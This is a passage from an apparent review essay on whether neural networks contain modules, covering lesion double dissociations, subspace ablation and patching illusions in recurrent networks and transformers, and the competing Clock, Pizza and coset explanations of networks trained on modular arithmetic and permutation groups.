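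Damage to the pathway from spelling mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, and damage to the clean-up pathway mainly impaired the reading of concrete ones. A plausible reason is that concrete words have more features and so form stronger stable patterns, which makes them rely more on the clean-up. The two pathways did have different jobs, but neither job was reading one kind of word. Random damage to either pathway could also produce either deficit. Traditional reasoning treats one patient with each deficit as enough evidence for two separate modules, so a researcher who happened to see two lesions of a single pathway that produced opposite deficits would infer two modules that do not exist.

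Other double dissociations have similar alternative explanations. Some researchers argue that the brain has separate mechanisms for regular past tenses ("walked") and irregular ones ("went"), because damage can impair either and spare the other. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that modellers have proposed a single integrated system to explain this pattern too.

Researchers dispute how widely these counterexamples apply. *Double Dissociation in Artifical Neural Networks* reports on small networks trained on two tasks and then damaged, and considers how the results would scale up. A lesion in a small network can easily hit a few units that happen to matter more for one task, but this effect should average out when both tasks are spread across thousands of units. Some modellers concluded that genuine double dissociations do not arise in fully distributed networks. Plaut's network shows that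 a double dissociation between two functions an experimenter chose to test does not imply a separate module for each. However, it does not clearly refute the modellers' conclusion, because its two pathways already differ in what they do.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the inference on a device that engineers understand completely. In a simulation of the processor from an early Atari games console, they removed each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two games. If removing one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong and removing another stopped only Space Invaders, the two results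 would form a double dissociation between the games.

No transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong. Each helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and the games differ in which operations they use while starting up. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and think it unlikely to carry over to other games.

The processor does have modules, including registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. The lesions failed to reveal them because no module is dedicated to playing Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording think lesions would be more informative if the processor could repeat one mathematical operation at every step, so that each lesion affected a single function. They add that neuroscientists can rarely find behaviours that isolate a function in this way.

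Defenders of the inference reply that a double dissociation is evidence of modules, not proof. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater accepts that it cannot be a general principle for discovering modules, but he argues that patients' deficits still constrain theories. In his view, even a single dissociation can do so if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it. His example is phonological dyslexia, in which patients can still read most familiar words but struggle with invented ones, a pattern that is hard to explain with some connectionist models.

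This reply seems right, but it makes the evidence depend on how often a system without the proposed modules would produce the same deficits. Suppose one lesion in fifty to such a system produced the rarer deficit. Clinicians who examined several hundred patients would expect to see it a few times, and they would write about those patients rather than the others. A researcher can measure the rate directly in an artificial network by making thousands of lesions.

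### Recurrent networks that learn many tasks

Recurrent neural networks allow closer tests, because one small network can learn a whole set of tasks from cognitive psychology. A recurrent network updates the same units at every time step, which lets it hold information in memory. In a typical version, the list of activations h changes according to

h(t + 1) = (1 − α) h(t) + α f(W h(t) + V u(t) + b)

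where u is the input, W and V are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and α sets how much of the state changes at each step. The function f matters a good deal here. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), gives only positive activations, and tanh gives activations between −1 and 1.

Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one network on 20 related tasks. They found clusters of units that were active mainly in tasks that shared a computation. Silencing a cluster impaired performance on those tasks but not on others. This might suggest that the network contains a separate module for each task or family of tasks.

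Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, argue for a different division. They say the network learns dynamical motifs, which are patterns of activity that each carry out one computation, such as remembering a direction, and reuses them in whichever tasks need them. These motifs may also be modules, but they are divided by computation rather than by task.

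Driscoll and colleagues tested whether different tasks share fixed points, which are states a recurrent network remains in once it reaches them, as long as its input stays constant. In one task, MemoryPro, the network sees a direction, waits, and responds in that direction. In another, MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction. During the wait, the fixed points formed a ring, and the network's position on the ring stored the direction. The researchers blended the cue for one task into the cue for the other in steps of 5% and located the fixed points at every step. The ring persisted throughout, so they concluded that both tasks use the same one. When they blended the cues for two tasks with little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped from one place to another. They acknowledge that a jump is weaker evidence than a smooth change, because another way of blending the cues might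 have avoided it.

Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing. Task groupings were also more similar across trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, which suggests that learning produced them.

In a network trained on 15 tasks, lesions produced a double dissociation between two tasks that shared part of their computation. The network received stimuli through two channels, called modalities. Silencing one cluster of units disrupted a task that relied on modality 1 but had little effect on the corresponding task for modality 2, and silencing another cluster had the reverse effect. Yet both tasks stored directions on the same ring. The separation lay in how the network handled the two inputs, although the lesions alone could suggest that each task had a complete module. The cluster boundaries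 were also partly a matter of choice, since Driscoll and colleagues note that their clustering threshold is arbitrary, and they combined neighbouring clusters for two of the six lesions.

Their most direct evidence against a module for every task comes from learning. They first trained networks on other tasks, then froze all existing weights and trained only the cue for MemoryAnti, so the networks had to perform the new task by reusing what they had already learned. Training on two earlier tasks, one that required an opposite response and one that required a remembered direction, worked about as well as training on all fourteen others. Networks that had learned no task with an opposite response learned slowly and unreliably. If every task had its own module, the choice of earlier tasks should not matter in this way.

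The clusters were easy to see with softplus units but not with tanh units. Driscoll and colleagues argue that the tanh networks also had clusters, but "not aligned to unit axes". A network benefits from keeping computations that might interfere with one another in perpendicular subspaces. Two patterns of activity without negative values can be perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, because otherwise their dot product is positive. Using softplus units, which are never negative, therefore favours a separate set of units for each computation. Tanh units can take negative values, which allows perpendicular patterns that share units, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). A researcher may therefore see clusters of units with one activation function but not the other, even if the computations are equally separate.

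### Units, rotations and linear maps

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turned this suggestion into a test. They searched for a matrix Q that converts the activations h into new coordinates z = Qh, divided into three blocks: one for task A, one for task B, and a residual for everything else. They allowed Q three levels of freedom:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so each unit belongs to one block.
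- A rotation turns the axes but leaves lengths and angles unchanged, so a block can be a set of directions that each involve every unit.
- A bounded linear map can also stretch and skew the space, with a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others.

Suppose two units carry two quantities, p and q. If their activations are p + q and p − q, reordering the units doesn't separate p from q, but rotating the activations by 45 degrees does. If the activations are p + q and q, the directions for p and q are only 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can give each its own axis, but a linear map can, by subtracting the second activation from the first. Each of these kinds of transformation includes the ones before it.

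For the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained Q so that a simple readout from each block could produce the right answers for its task. They then ran the network on new trials. At every time step they converted the activations to the new coordinates, set one block to zero, and converted back. They scored the result with a double dissociation index:

index = smaller drop on the targeted task − larger drop on the other task

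They set negative values to zero. A positive index means performance on each task drops more under the ablation aimed at that task than under the other ablation, which rules out the explanation that both tasks use one resource and one is harder.

Their simpler experiment shows the arithmetic. Ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report on whichever a cue indicated. Averaged over the networks, accuracy was as follows:

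| Condition | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace ablated | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace ablated | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual ablated | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The drops on the targeted tasks are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the larger drop on the other task is 3.6. These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Since guessing would be right half the time, a perfect dissociation would score only about 0.37. Permutations and rotations gave an index close to zero at every subspace size, so these networks needed a linear map.

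For the main experiment, Saha and colleagues returned to the kind of network that Yang and colleagues had studied, with 256 units and 11 tasks. They compared a task called Anti, which requires a response opposite to a stimulus, with DM1, which requires a judgement of which of two stimuli is stronger. They first measured how selective each unit was by comparing how much its activity varied in the two tasks. By their criterion, 74% of units were specialised in the softplus network and 30% in the tanh network. The dissociation index was:

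| Method of separation | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by selectivity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A learned permutation raised the tanh figure only to 0.08. The zero means that the damage to the wrong task was at least as large as the smaller of the intended effects, not that ablating selective units had no effect. Directions that combined several units separated the tasks much better, as Driscoll and colleagues would predict.

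All these figures come from one pair of tasks, chosen because they require nothing in common. Saha and colleagues also paired DM1 with a version that added a delay, and with a version that required the network to ignore one modality. The best index for either pair was about 0.05 in softplus networks and essentially zero in tanh networks. We should expect such low values if these tasks share most of their computation, and they fit the account of shared motifs better than the account of a separate module for each task. They also limit the claim in the paper's title, because whether a network counts as modular depends on which tasks the researcher compares.

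### Whether the search finds modules or makes them

A linear map of 256 units has 65,536 adjustable numbers, enough that the search might create a dissociation that reflects nothing in the network. The controls therefore matter at least as much as the index.

Saha and colleagues tested every ablation on 500 new trials per task, which guards against a map that only fits chance features of the training trials. Selection could still have inflated the results. During training they kept the version of the map with the largest estimated drops on the targeted tasks, and the linear figures of 0.70 and 0.47 are the highest across all the subspace sizes and stretching limits they tried. But they selected the results for pairs of overlapping tasks in the same way, and those figures never rose much above 0.05, so selection alone is unlikely to explain 0.47.

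They ran two further controls on the motion and colour networks. For each learned map, they tried 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts in random directions. These gave an average index of 0.0009. They also trained new maps on shuffled answers, which gave an index of 0.010, compared with 0.261 for maps trained on the correct answers. Neither the flexibility of the maps nor the training procedure can produce the dissociation by itself.

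The controls do not rule out that the network carries information about motion and colour along different directions but makes both decisions with the same machinery. Shuffling removes any relation between the activations and the answers, so it cannot test for this. A blindfold impairs sight and spares hearing, and earplugs do the reverse, but this doesn't show that people weigh what they see and what they hear by separate processes. Motion and colour reached these networks through separate inputs, so ablating the motion subspace may act like a blindfold. Ablating the residual lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points, as damage to shared machinery would.

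A researcher could get a useful baseline by leaving the recurrent weights random, training only the output, and repeating the search. If this network could do the task and had a similar index, the separation would come from the inputs and not from anything the recurrent weights had learned. Saha and colleagues did not run an untrained control for any of their networks.

A similar worry about Anti and DM1 is that the ablation removes the cue that identifies the task. This is less convincing, because every task in the overlapping pairs also had its own cue, yet the search found almost nothing in those pairs.

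Saha and colleagues trained maps to separate the content of an image from its artistic style in vision models, and the meaning of a sentence from its grammatical form in language models. The paper's abstract states that these "dissociate under subspace ablation", but the experiments tested the separation by retrieval. For each image, the researchers found its nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared its content or style. In Swin-Base, an image classifier, neighbours in the style subspace were 16.1 times as likely to share an image's style as neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7.2 when the map was a rotation and 1.1 when it was a permutation. The corresponding ratios for content were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0.

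These separations held for new scenes and styles. With randomly permuted labels, all the ratios for Swin-Base stayed near 1. On images of handwritten digits in different styles, the search could separate content from style but, as expected, not content from the digit's category, because any full description of the content already determines the category. In the ResNet family of image classifiers, style was hard to separate at all.

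Like a probe, retrieval shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Linear maps make this limit more serious because they can amplify a faint signal until it determines which images count as neighbours. In some settings the map stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, although Saha and colleagues also found good separation at much lower ratios. They note that paraphrases in the language experiments often share words, which makes retrieval by meaning easier. An untrained model might do well on that part of the test, as untrained networks did on some of the probing tasks in the previous section. Saha and colleagues suggest testing behaviour next, by removing the content subspace and checking whether the model gets worse at recognising objects but not at judging textures.

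### When patching a subspace creates the effect

A behavioural test can mislead as well, because changing a subspace may switch on a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for subspace patching, which replaces the activation along a chosen direction and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. If v is a direction of length 1, s the activation on the source input and h the activation on the current input, the patched activation is

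h + (v · s − v · h) v

Their toy network copies a number x to the output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only the third unit carries x to the output, since the first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose x is 1 and we patch from an input where x is 3. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 3) and an output of 3, as it should, while patching either of the other units alone leaves the output at 1.

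Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the activations to (2, 1, 1) and the output to 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch works perfectly, although it leaves the third unit unchanged. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and passes part of it to the second, which is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant.

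An obvious objection is that this depends on the choice of axes. Along the supposedly illusory direction, the hidden activity is x/√2 and the output weight is √2, so that direction alone accounts for the whole output. The contributions of the perpendicular directions cancel, because (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −x and the third unit contributes x. We can rotate the axes so that the illusory direction carries the signal and the third unit is a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. On this view, the patch found a real pathway, and calling it an illusion only expresses a preference for the original units.

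Makelov and colleagues accept this point for the toy network but argue that it does not carry over to a transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as a multi-layer perceptron and the residual stream. For the reply to hold, almost every perceptron layer between two communicating components would also have to contain matched pathways that represent the same feature and cancel out, which they find implausible. Their argument seems persuasive when there is independent evidence about which components produce the behaviour. Without such evidence, it is harder to say which of two equally effective directions is the real one.

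They had such evidence for one task in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence that names Mary and John, names John again as the person giving something, and ends just before the recipient's name. The model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that certain attention heads write the position of the repeated name to the residual stream, later heads use it to select the other name, and the perceptron layer in between contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find one direction in the residual stream and another in that perceptron layer that would make the model favour the wrong name when patched. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

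| What they patched | Perceptron layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The full activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the perceptron layer, patching one direction had a far larger effect than patching the whole layer, and removing the part of that direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect. The layer converts 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions cannot affect its output. In the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that later heads cannot read made little difference.

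These figures come from sentences with new names, objects and wording, so testing on held-out data does not protect against the problem. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the perceptron layer's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. So a successful patch of this kind is little evidence that the layer learned to represent the position of a name.

The same thing happened with facts in a larger GPT-2 model. Patching one direction in a perceptron layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when the disconnected part of that direction was removed. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a common way to edit a fact, by making a small change to one layer's weights, is approximately equivalent to intervening on a single direction. This may explain why such edits work even in layers where the fact does not seem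 to be stored.

Recurrent networks may be less vulnerable. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the residual stream safer because everything the model computes at a token has to pass through it. The state of a recurrent network is a similar bottleneck. But the linear maps that Saha and colleagues use introduce a different risk. With a rotation, ablation removes activity along the same directions that the rotation reads. A skewed map can read activity along one direction and change it along another, so ablation could push the network into a state it never normally enters. Controls with random maps or shuffled answers would not reveal this, because the effect requires a direction along which activity varies with the task. The index of 0.37 for Anti and DM1 avoids this risk because it came from a rotation, but the motion and colour networks dissociated only under a linear map. Comparing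 their activations after ablation with the range on ordinary trials would help to show whether the errors came from losing the subspace or from entering an unfamiliar state.

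## Rival algorithms in networks trained on clock arithmetic

The studies discussed so far mostly asked whether a network has separate parts. For small networks that learn modular addition, researchers largely agree on the parts but disagree about which algorithm those parts run. Modular addition, which is unrelated to modules, means computing (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. On a clock, p is 12, so four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

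### Neurons tuned to one frequency

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Long after memorising those pairs, the network learned to answer the others too.

Its activations were periodic. As a runs from 0 to p, a typical neuron's activation rises and falls like a wave, and the number of complete waves is the neuron's frequency, k. Each step of 1 in a then moves the wave on by an angle of

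w = 2πk/p

For 433 of the 512 neurons in the perceptron layer, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variance. Only five frequencies mattered: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues sorted these neurons by frequency and found that each group influenced the output almost entirely through a sine and a cosine of its own frequency.

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's logits greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing all the others at once cut the loss by 70%. This partition is much better supported than the clusters in image classifiers because the network depends on the frequencies that define it.

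*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes these waves to a lottery ticket mechanism in two-layer networks. In accounts of this kind, some parts of a network get a head start because their random initial weights happen to suit the task. Even if this correctly explains why training produces the waves, it doesn't establish what the network does with them.

### Two ways to add on a circle

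The two best-known answers both begin by placing each number on a circle:

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa) and E_b = (cos wb, sin wb)

With p = 12 and k = 1, these points are the hour marks on a clock face. A higher k gives the same points in a different order if p is prime.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that their network adds the two angles, an algorithm that later work calls the Clock. It uses two identities from school trigonometry:

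cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

For each possible answer c, the network then computes

logit = cos(w(a + b)) · cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) · sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c))

This logit is largest when c is the right answer, because a difference of p turns the angle through exactly k full circles. A single frequency may leave only a small gap between the right answer and a wrong one. With p = 59 and k = 1, an answer off by one scores 0.994 instead of 1, but with k = 17 it scores −0.24. Adding logits from several frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

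The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described an algorithm that avoids this. It takes the average of the two points:

(E_a + E_b) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre of the circle. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which slice of the disc contains the average, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

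Two difficulties remain. The line lies at half the angle the network needs, and the cosine in front can be negative, which flips the average to the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values solve both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. If the average is (x, y), then

|x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b))

The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Combining the two with c, as in the Clock, produces

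logit ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Ordinary neurons can easily compute an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Multiplication is harder for them, but attention can do it, because a head multiplies the information it takes from each token by the weight it gives that token.

Take p = 59, a = 50 and b = 21. The sum is 71, so the right answer is 12, and a − b is 29. The logits for the right answer are:

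| Frequency | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| k = 2 | 1 | 0.999 |

On the circle with k = 1, the two numbers are almost opposite each other. Their average is so close to the centre that the network can barely identify which slice contains it. Doubling the frequency solves this by bringing the two numbers almost together. Using several frequencies therefore has an added benefit for a Pizza network, since each frequency works poorly for different pairs of numbers.

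The Clock and Pizza algorithms both run separately at each frequency and add the results. Both predict that neurons will form groups tuned to single frequencies, and that removing an important frequency will damage the network's performance. Finding these groups therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 between the two algorithms, however striking the groups are. A researcher has to look at how the logits change with a − b to tell the algorithms apart.

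### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Model A had constant attention, which gave the two input numbers fixed weights, so only its neurons could do anything more complicated than adding. Model B had ordinary attention. Both models placed the numbers on circles.

The researchers first kept only one circle from each model's embeddings. Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain values of a − b, as expected of the Pizza algorithm. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. When the researchers kept the six strongest directions in the embeddings, enough for three circles, Model A's accuracy was 91.4% and Model B's was 100%.

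Once a circle was isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. The formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock formula would fit fairly well even if the Pizza formula were exactly right. In that case, the squared correlation between the Clock formula and the logits would be (2/π)² / ½, or about 0.81. A researcher who had thought only of the Clock might therefore have found 75% encouraging.

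A sum of Clock terms explained 95% of the variance in Nanda and colleagues' earlier network, which is more than it would explain in a network that used only the Pizza algorithm. This favours the Clock for their network, although they had no Pizza formula to compare it with.

Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between the models into two tests. One uses the logit of the right answer for every pair of inputs:

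distance irrelevance = average spread among pairs with the same a − b / spread among all pairs

Spread here means standard deviation. If a − b alone determines the logit, as in the Pizza, the logits for pairs with the same difference have no spread and the score is 0. If the variation has nothing to do with a − b, the score is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85, and Zhong and colleagues treat scores below 0.4 as typical of the Pizza. A high score is less informative, because a perfect Clock would give every right answer the same logit and leave no spread to measure. Model B's 0.85 therefore describes the pattern of its departures from a perfect Clock.

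The other test, gradient symmetry, compares how the logit of an answer c responds to small changes in E_a and E_b. The score is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two points, so the same change to either has the same effect and the score is 1. For the Clock, the gradients point at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so their similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero.

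Model A scored 0.99, as the Pizza predicts, but Model B scored 0.33, which is not close to what either the Clock or the Pizza predicts. Zhong and colleagues suggest that hybrids may exist, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

There is a good reason to use both tests. Each of the three main circles in Model A had a companion circle that contributed

logit ≈ −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

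This term is strongest where the main circle is weakest. If a network added 0.42 times this term to the Pizza's term, the factor that depends on a − b would range only from 0.42 to 0.72, instead of from 0 to 1. The logits could then look much more like a Clock's, and the Clock formula could fit them far better than 81%. The gradients would still be symmetric, because the companion also uses only a sum. In Model A the companions had little influence, and accuracy was still 99.7% without them. But in general, a good fit to the Clock formula is weaker evidence for the Clock than it seems unless someone has also measured the gradients.

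The strongest evidence that the two algorithms are different mechanisms comes from changing the architecture. Zhong and colleagues blended constant attention with ordinary attention in varying proportions and trained a new network each time. Networks with little ordinary attention mostly learned the Pizza, and those with more mostly learned the Clock. In wider networks, which have more capacity outside attention, the change came at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. We should expect both results if the Clock depends on attention to multiply. The link is not strict, since after several tries Zhong and colleagues also found a Pizza in a very wide network with fully ordinary attention.

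The Clock and the Pizza are not the only possibilities. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments had circular embeddings, as did between 6% and 12% of the networks with two to four layers. The other networks placed numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out their algorithms. Evidence against the Clock therefore supports the Pizza only in a network with circular embeddings.

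### Matrices or cosets

A similar dispute arose over networks that learn to combine permutations, or shuffles. Given two shuffles of five objects, the network must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 possible shuffles, and the order of the two can change the result.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a generalisation of the Clock, which can be illustrated by shuffling three cups. The six possible shuffles correspond to the six ways of fitting an equilateral triangle back onto itself: leaving it alone, two rotations and three reflections. Each of these can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix, and doing one shuffle after another corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation. A representation is irreducible if it does not break down into smaller,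 independent representations.

The trace of a matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is 2 for leaving the triangle alone, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation. A network could therefore multiply the matrices for the two shuffles, multiply the result by the inverse of each possible answer's matrix, and take the trace. Only the inverse of the right answer undoes the two shuffles and gives a trace of 2. In modular addition, the matrix for a is a rotation through the angle wa, and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's logit.

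The neurons in Chughtai and colleagues' main network also formed groups. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used a four-dimensional representation, seven used a one-dimensional representation that records only whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps, and two never fired.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. Suppose we want to know whether cup 1 ends up in position 3 after two shuffles. It does if the first shuffle puts cup 1 in the position from which the second shuffle moves a cup to position 3. A neuron can check whether these two positions match by receiving one as a positive number and the other as a negative number. If they match, the sum is zero. A neuron passes on only positive sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect the negative ones.

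If either neuron fires, cup 1 is not in position 3, and the network can raise the logits of all shuffles that put it in another position. Nine such checks, one for each pairing of cup and position, identify any shuffle of three cups, and 25 are enough for five objects. The shuffles that leave cup 1 in place form a subgroup, so combining any two of them gives another. The shuffles that send cup 1 to a given other position form a coset of that subgroup. On this account, the neurons detect cosets without multiplying matrices.

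The two algorithms are hard to tell apart from their outputs. For three cups, the trace in the matrix account equals the number of cups that a candidate answer puts in the right place, minus 1. That gives 2 when all three are right, 0 when one is, and −1 when none are. An algorithm that counts correctly placed cups therefore ranks the answers in the same order as one that multiplies matrices. Chughtai and colleagues found that the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in their network's logits. Stander and colleagues point out that coset counting also produces such correlations, and that most of the other evidence for the matrix account, including the ablations, fits their coset account too.

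The networks showed patterns that the matrix account had not predicted. Across 228 networks, 128 trained on shuffles of five objects and 100 on shuffles of six, more than 99% of neurons gave less variable responses within the cosets of some subgroup, and most had almost exactly one value per coset. Choosing the best subgroup for each neuron, out of 156 for five objects or 1,455 for six, would produce some matches by chance, but not such close ones. Neurons tuned to the same coset also had similar output weights, with a correlation of 81%. The correlation was about zero for neurons tuned to different but closely related subgroups, which often share a representation.

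Stander and colleagues also intervened on the networks. Reversing the sign of one input to every neuron reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing each neuron's response with an absolute value, so that it could respond to mismatches of either sign, lowered the loss. All these results fit the coset account, and they found the last one strange under the matrix account. But *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports the same interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, with results in the same direction. The interventions could have produced evidence against the coset account, but the results Stander and colleagues obtained give it much less support.

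### Explanations as proofs of accuracy

Wu and colleagues argue that each side had found half of the structure. In the three-cup example, every matrix rearranges the corners of the triangle. Suppose a neuron's input depends on how far along a fixed direction a shuffle places one corner. All shuffles that move that corner to the same place then give the same input, as the coset account requires. The input is also a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, as the representation account requires. Wu and colleagues prove that any input with both properties has this form. For five objects, the corresponding figure has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions.

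They found such corners in the weights of trained networks, and found that for each ordered pair of corners, some neuron compares where the shuffles move them. Neither earlier account had specified this step. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the networks multiply, and Stander and colleagues left many details of the weights unexplained.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the fuller account was good enough by turning it into a proof about each network's accuracy. A program built an idealised network that follows the account exactly. For each pair of inputs, it calculated how far the right answer leads in the idealised network, and an upper limit on how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised network's. If the lead is 5 and the difference can reduce it by at most 2, the real network must also give the right answer. The share of pairs that pass this test is a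 guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

A false explanation cannot make the guarantee stronger than it should be, because the program measures the gap between the idealised network and the real one. The program could run the network on every pair without any understanding of how the network works, so a good explanation should save work. Here, the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so the program needs to check only one.

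Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles of five objects. Running every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the exact accuracy, which averaged 100%. Using their explanation instead took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks and zero for roughly half. Many of the failures had visible causes, such as missing pairs of corners. Among the 55 networks without these defects, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

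The proof based on cosets guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence against the coset account, because their program had to assume the worst about everything the account left open and may have been too pessimistic. They did not build a separate proof from the matrix account. The comparison therefore shows that their explanation is more complete than the earlier ones, but not that the earlier ones were wrong about the features they described.

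All 100 networks, including those that the new explanation failed to cover, had neurons that used single representations and responded to cosets. So someone who looked only at how the neurons divide into groups could not have distinguished the networks that Wu and colleagues could explain from the rest.

Wu and colleagues' account also explained a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Two of the representations for five objects have four dimensions, but networks learned one of them far more often. The smallest suitable set of corners has five members for the common one and ten for the other, so a complete set of pairs takes 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the other. Wu and colleagues knew the result before they explained it, but they had little room to adjust the explanation to fit because the mathematics fixes the numbers of corners.

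### Whether the distinction survives

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), treats the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one algorithm, describing both as approximate forms of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem gives conditions under which a set of remainders identifies a number. For example, 7 is the only whole number below 20 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 and 2 when divided by 5.

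A network working with p = 59 cannot use the theorem exactly. Because 59 is prime, arithmetic modulo 59 has no subgroups except zero alone and the whole set, and so no useful cosets. But a wave with k = 15 repeats every 59/15, or about 3.93, steps, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. These numbers form an approximate coset.

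Zhong and colleagues' Model A used frequencies 3, 17 and 44, and 44 is equivalent to 15 because 44 = 59 − 15. The Clock's logits for these frequencies show how the groups work together:

| Error in the answer | k = 15 | k = 17 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1.86 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 1.94 |

At each frequency, one of the wrong answers scores nearly as high as the right one, but the other frequencies separate the two. A Pizza network has the same pattern, except that the weight of each column depends on a − b. For 50 + 21, the weights are 0.39, 0.44 and 0.08. The right answer's total falls from 3 to 0.91, which is still higher than the 0.66 for an answer that is off by 4.

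*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports this structure in both Model A and a Clock network, and finds that after a suitable renumbering of the inputs, neurons from Model A look the same as what it calls simple neurons. We should expect this resemblance even if Zhong and colleagues were right, because both of their formulas contain cos(w(a + b − c)) and so imply groups of neurons that each narrow down the answer in this way. Finding the shared structure does not establish whether the remaining factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, is present.

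*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) places the claimed difference between the two circuits in the attention layer's output, where a Clock should produce the sum of the angles and a Pizza the sum of the vectors. All input pairs with the same sum should therefore share one point on the circle in a Clock network, but spread out along a line through its centre in a Pizza network. Checking for this pattern should be a more direct test than the two scores. It is worth doing before assuming that every network with ordinary attention is a Clock, because Model B's gradient score of 0.33 is well above the zero of a pure Clock.

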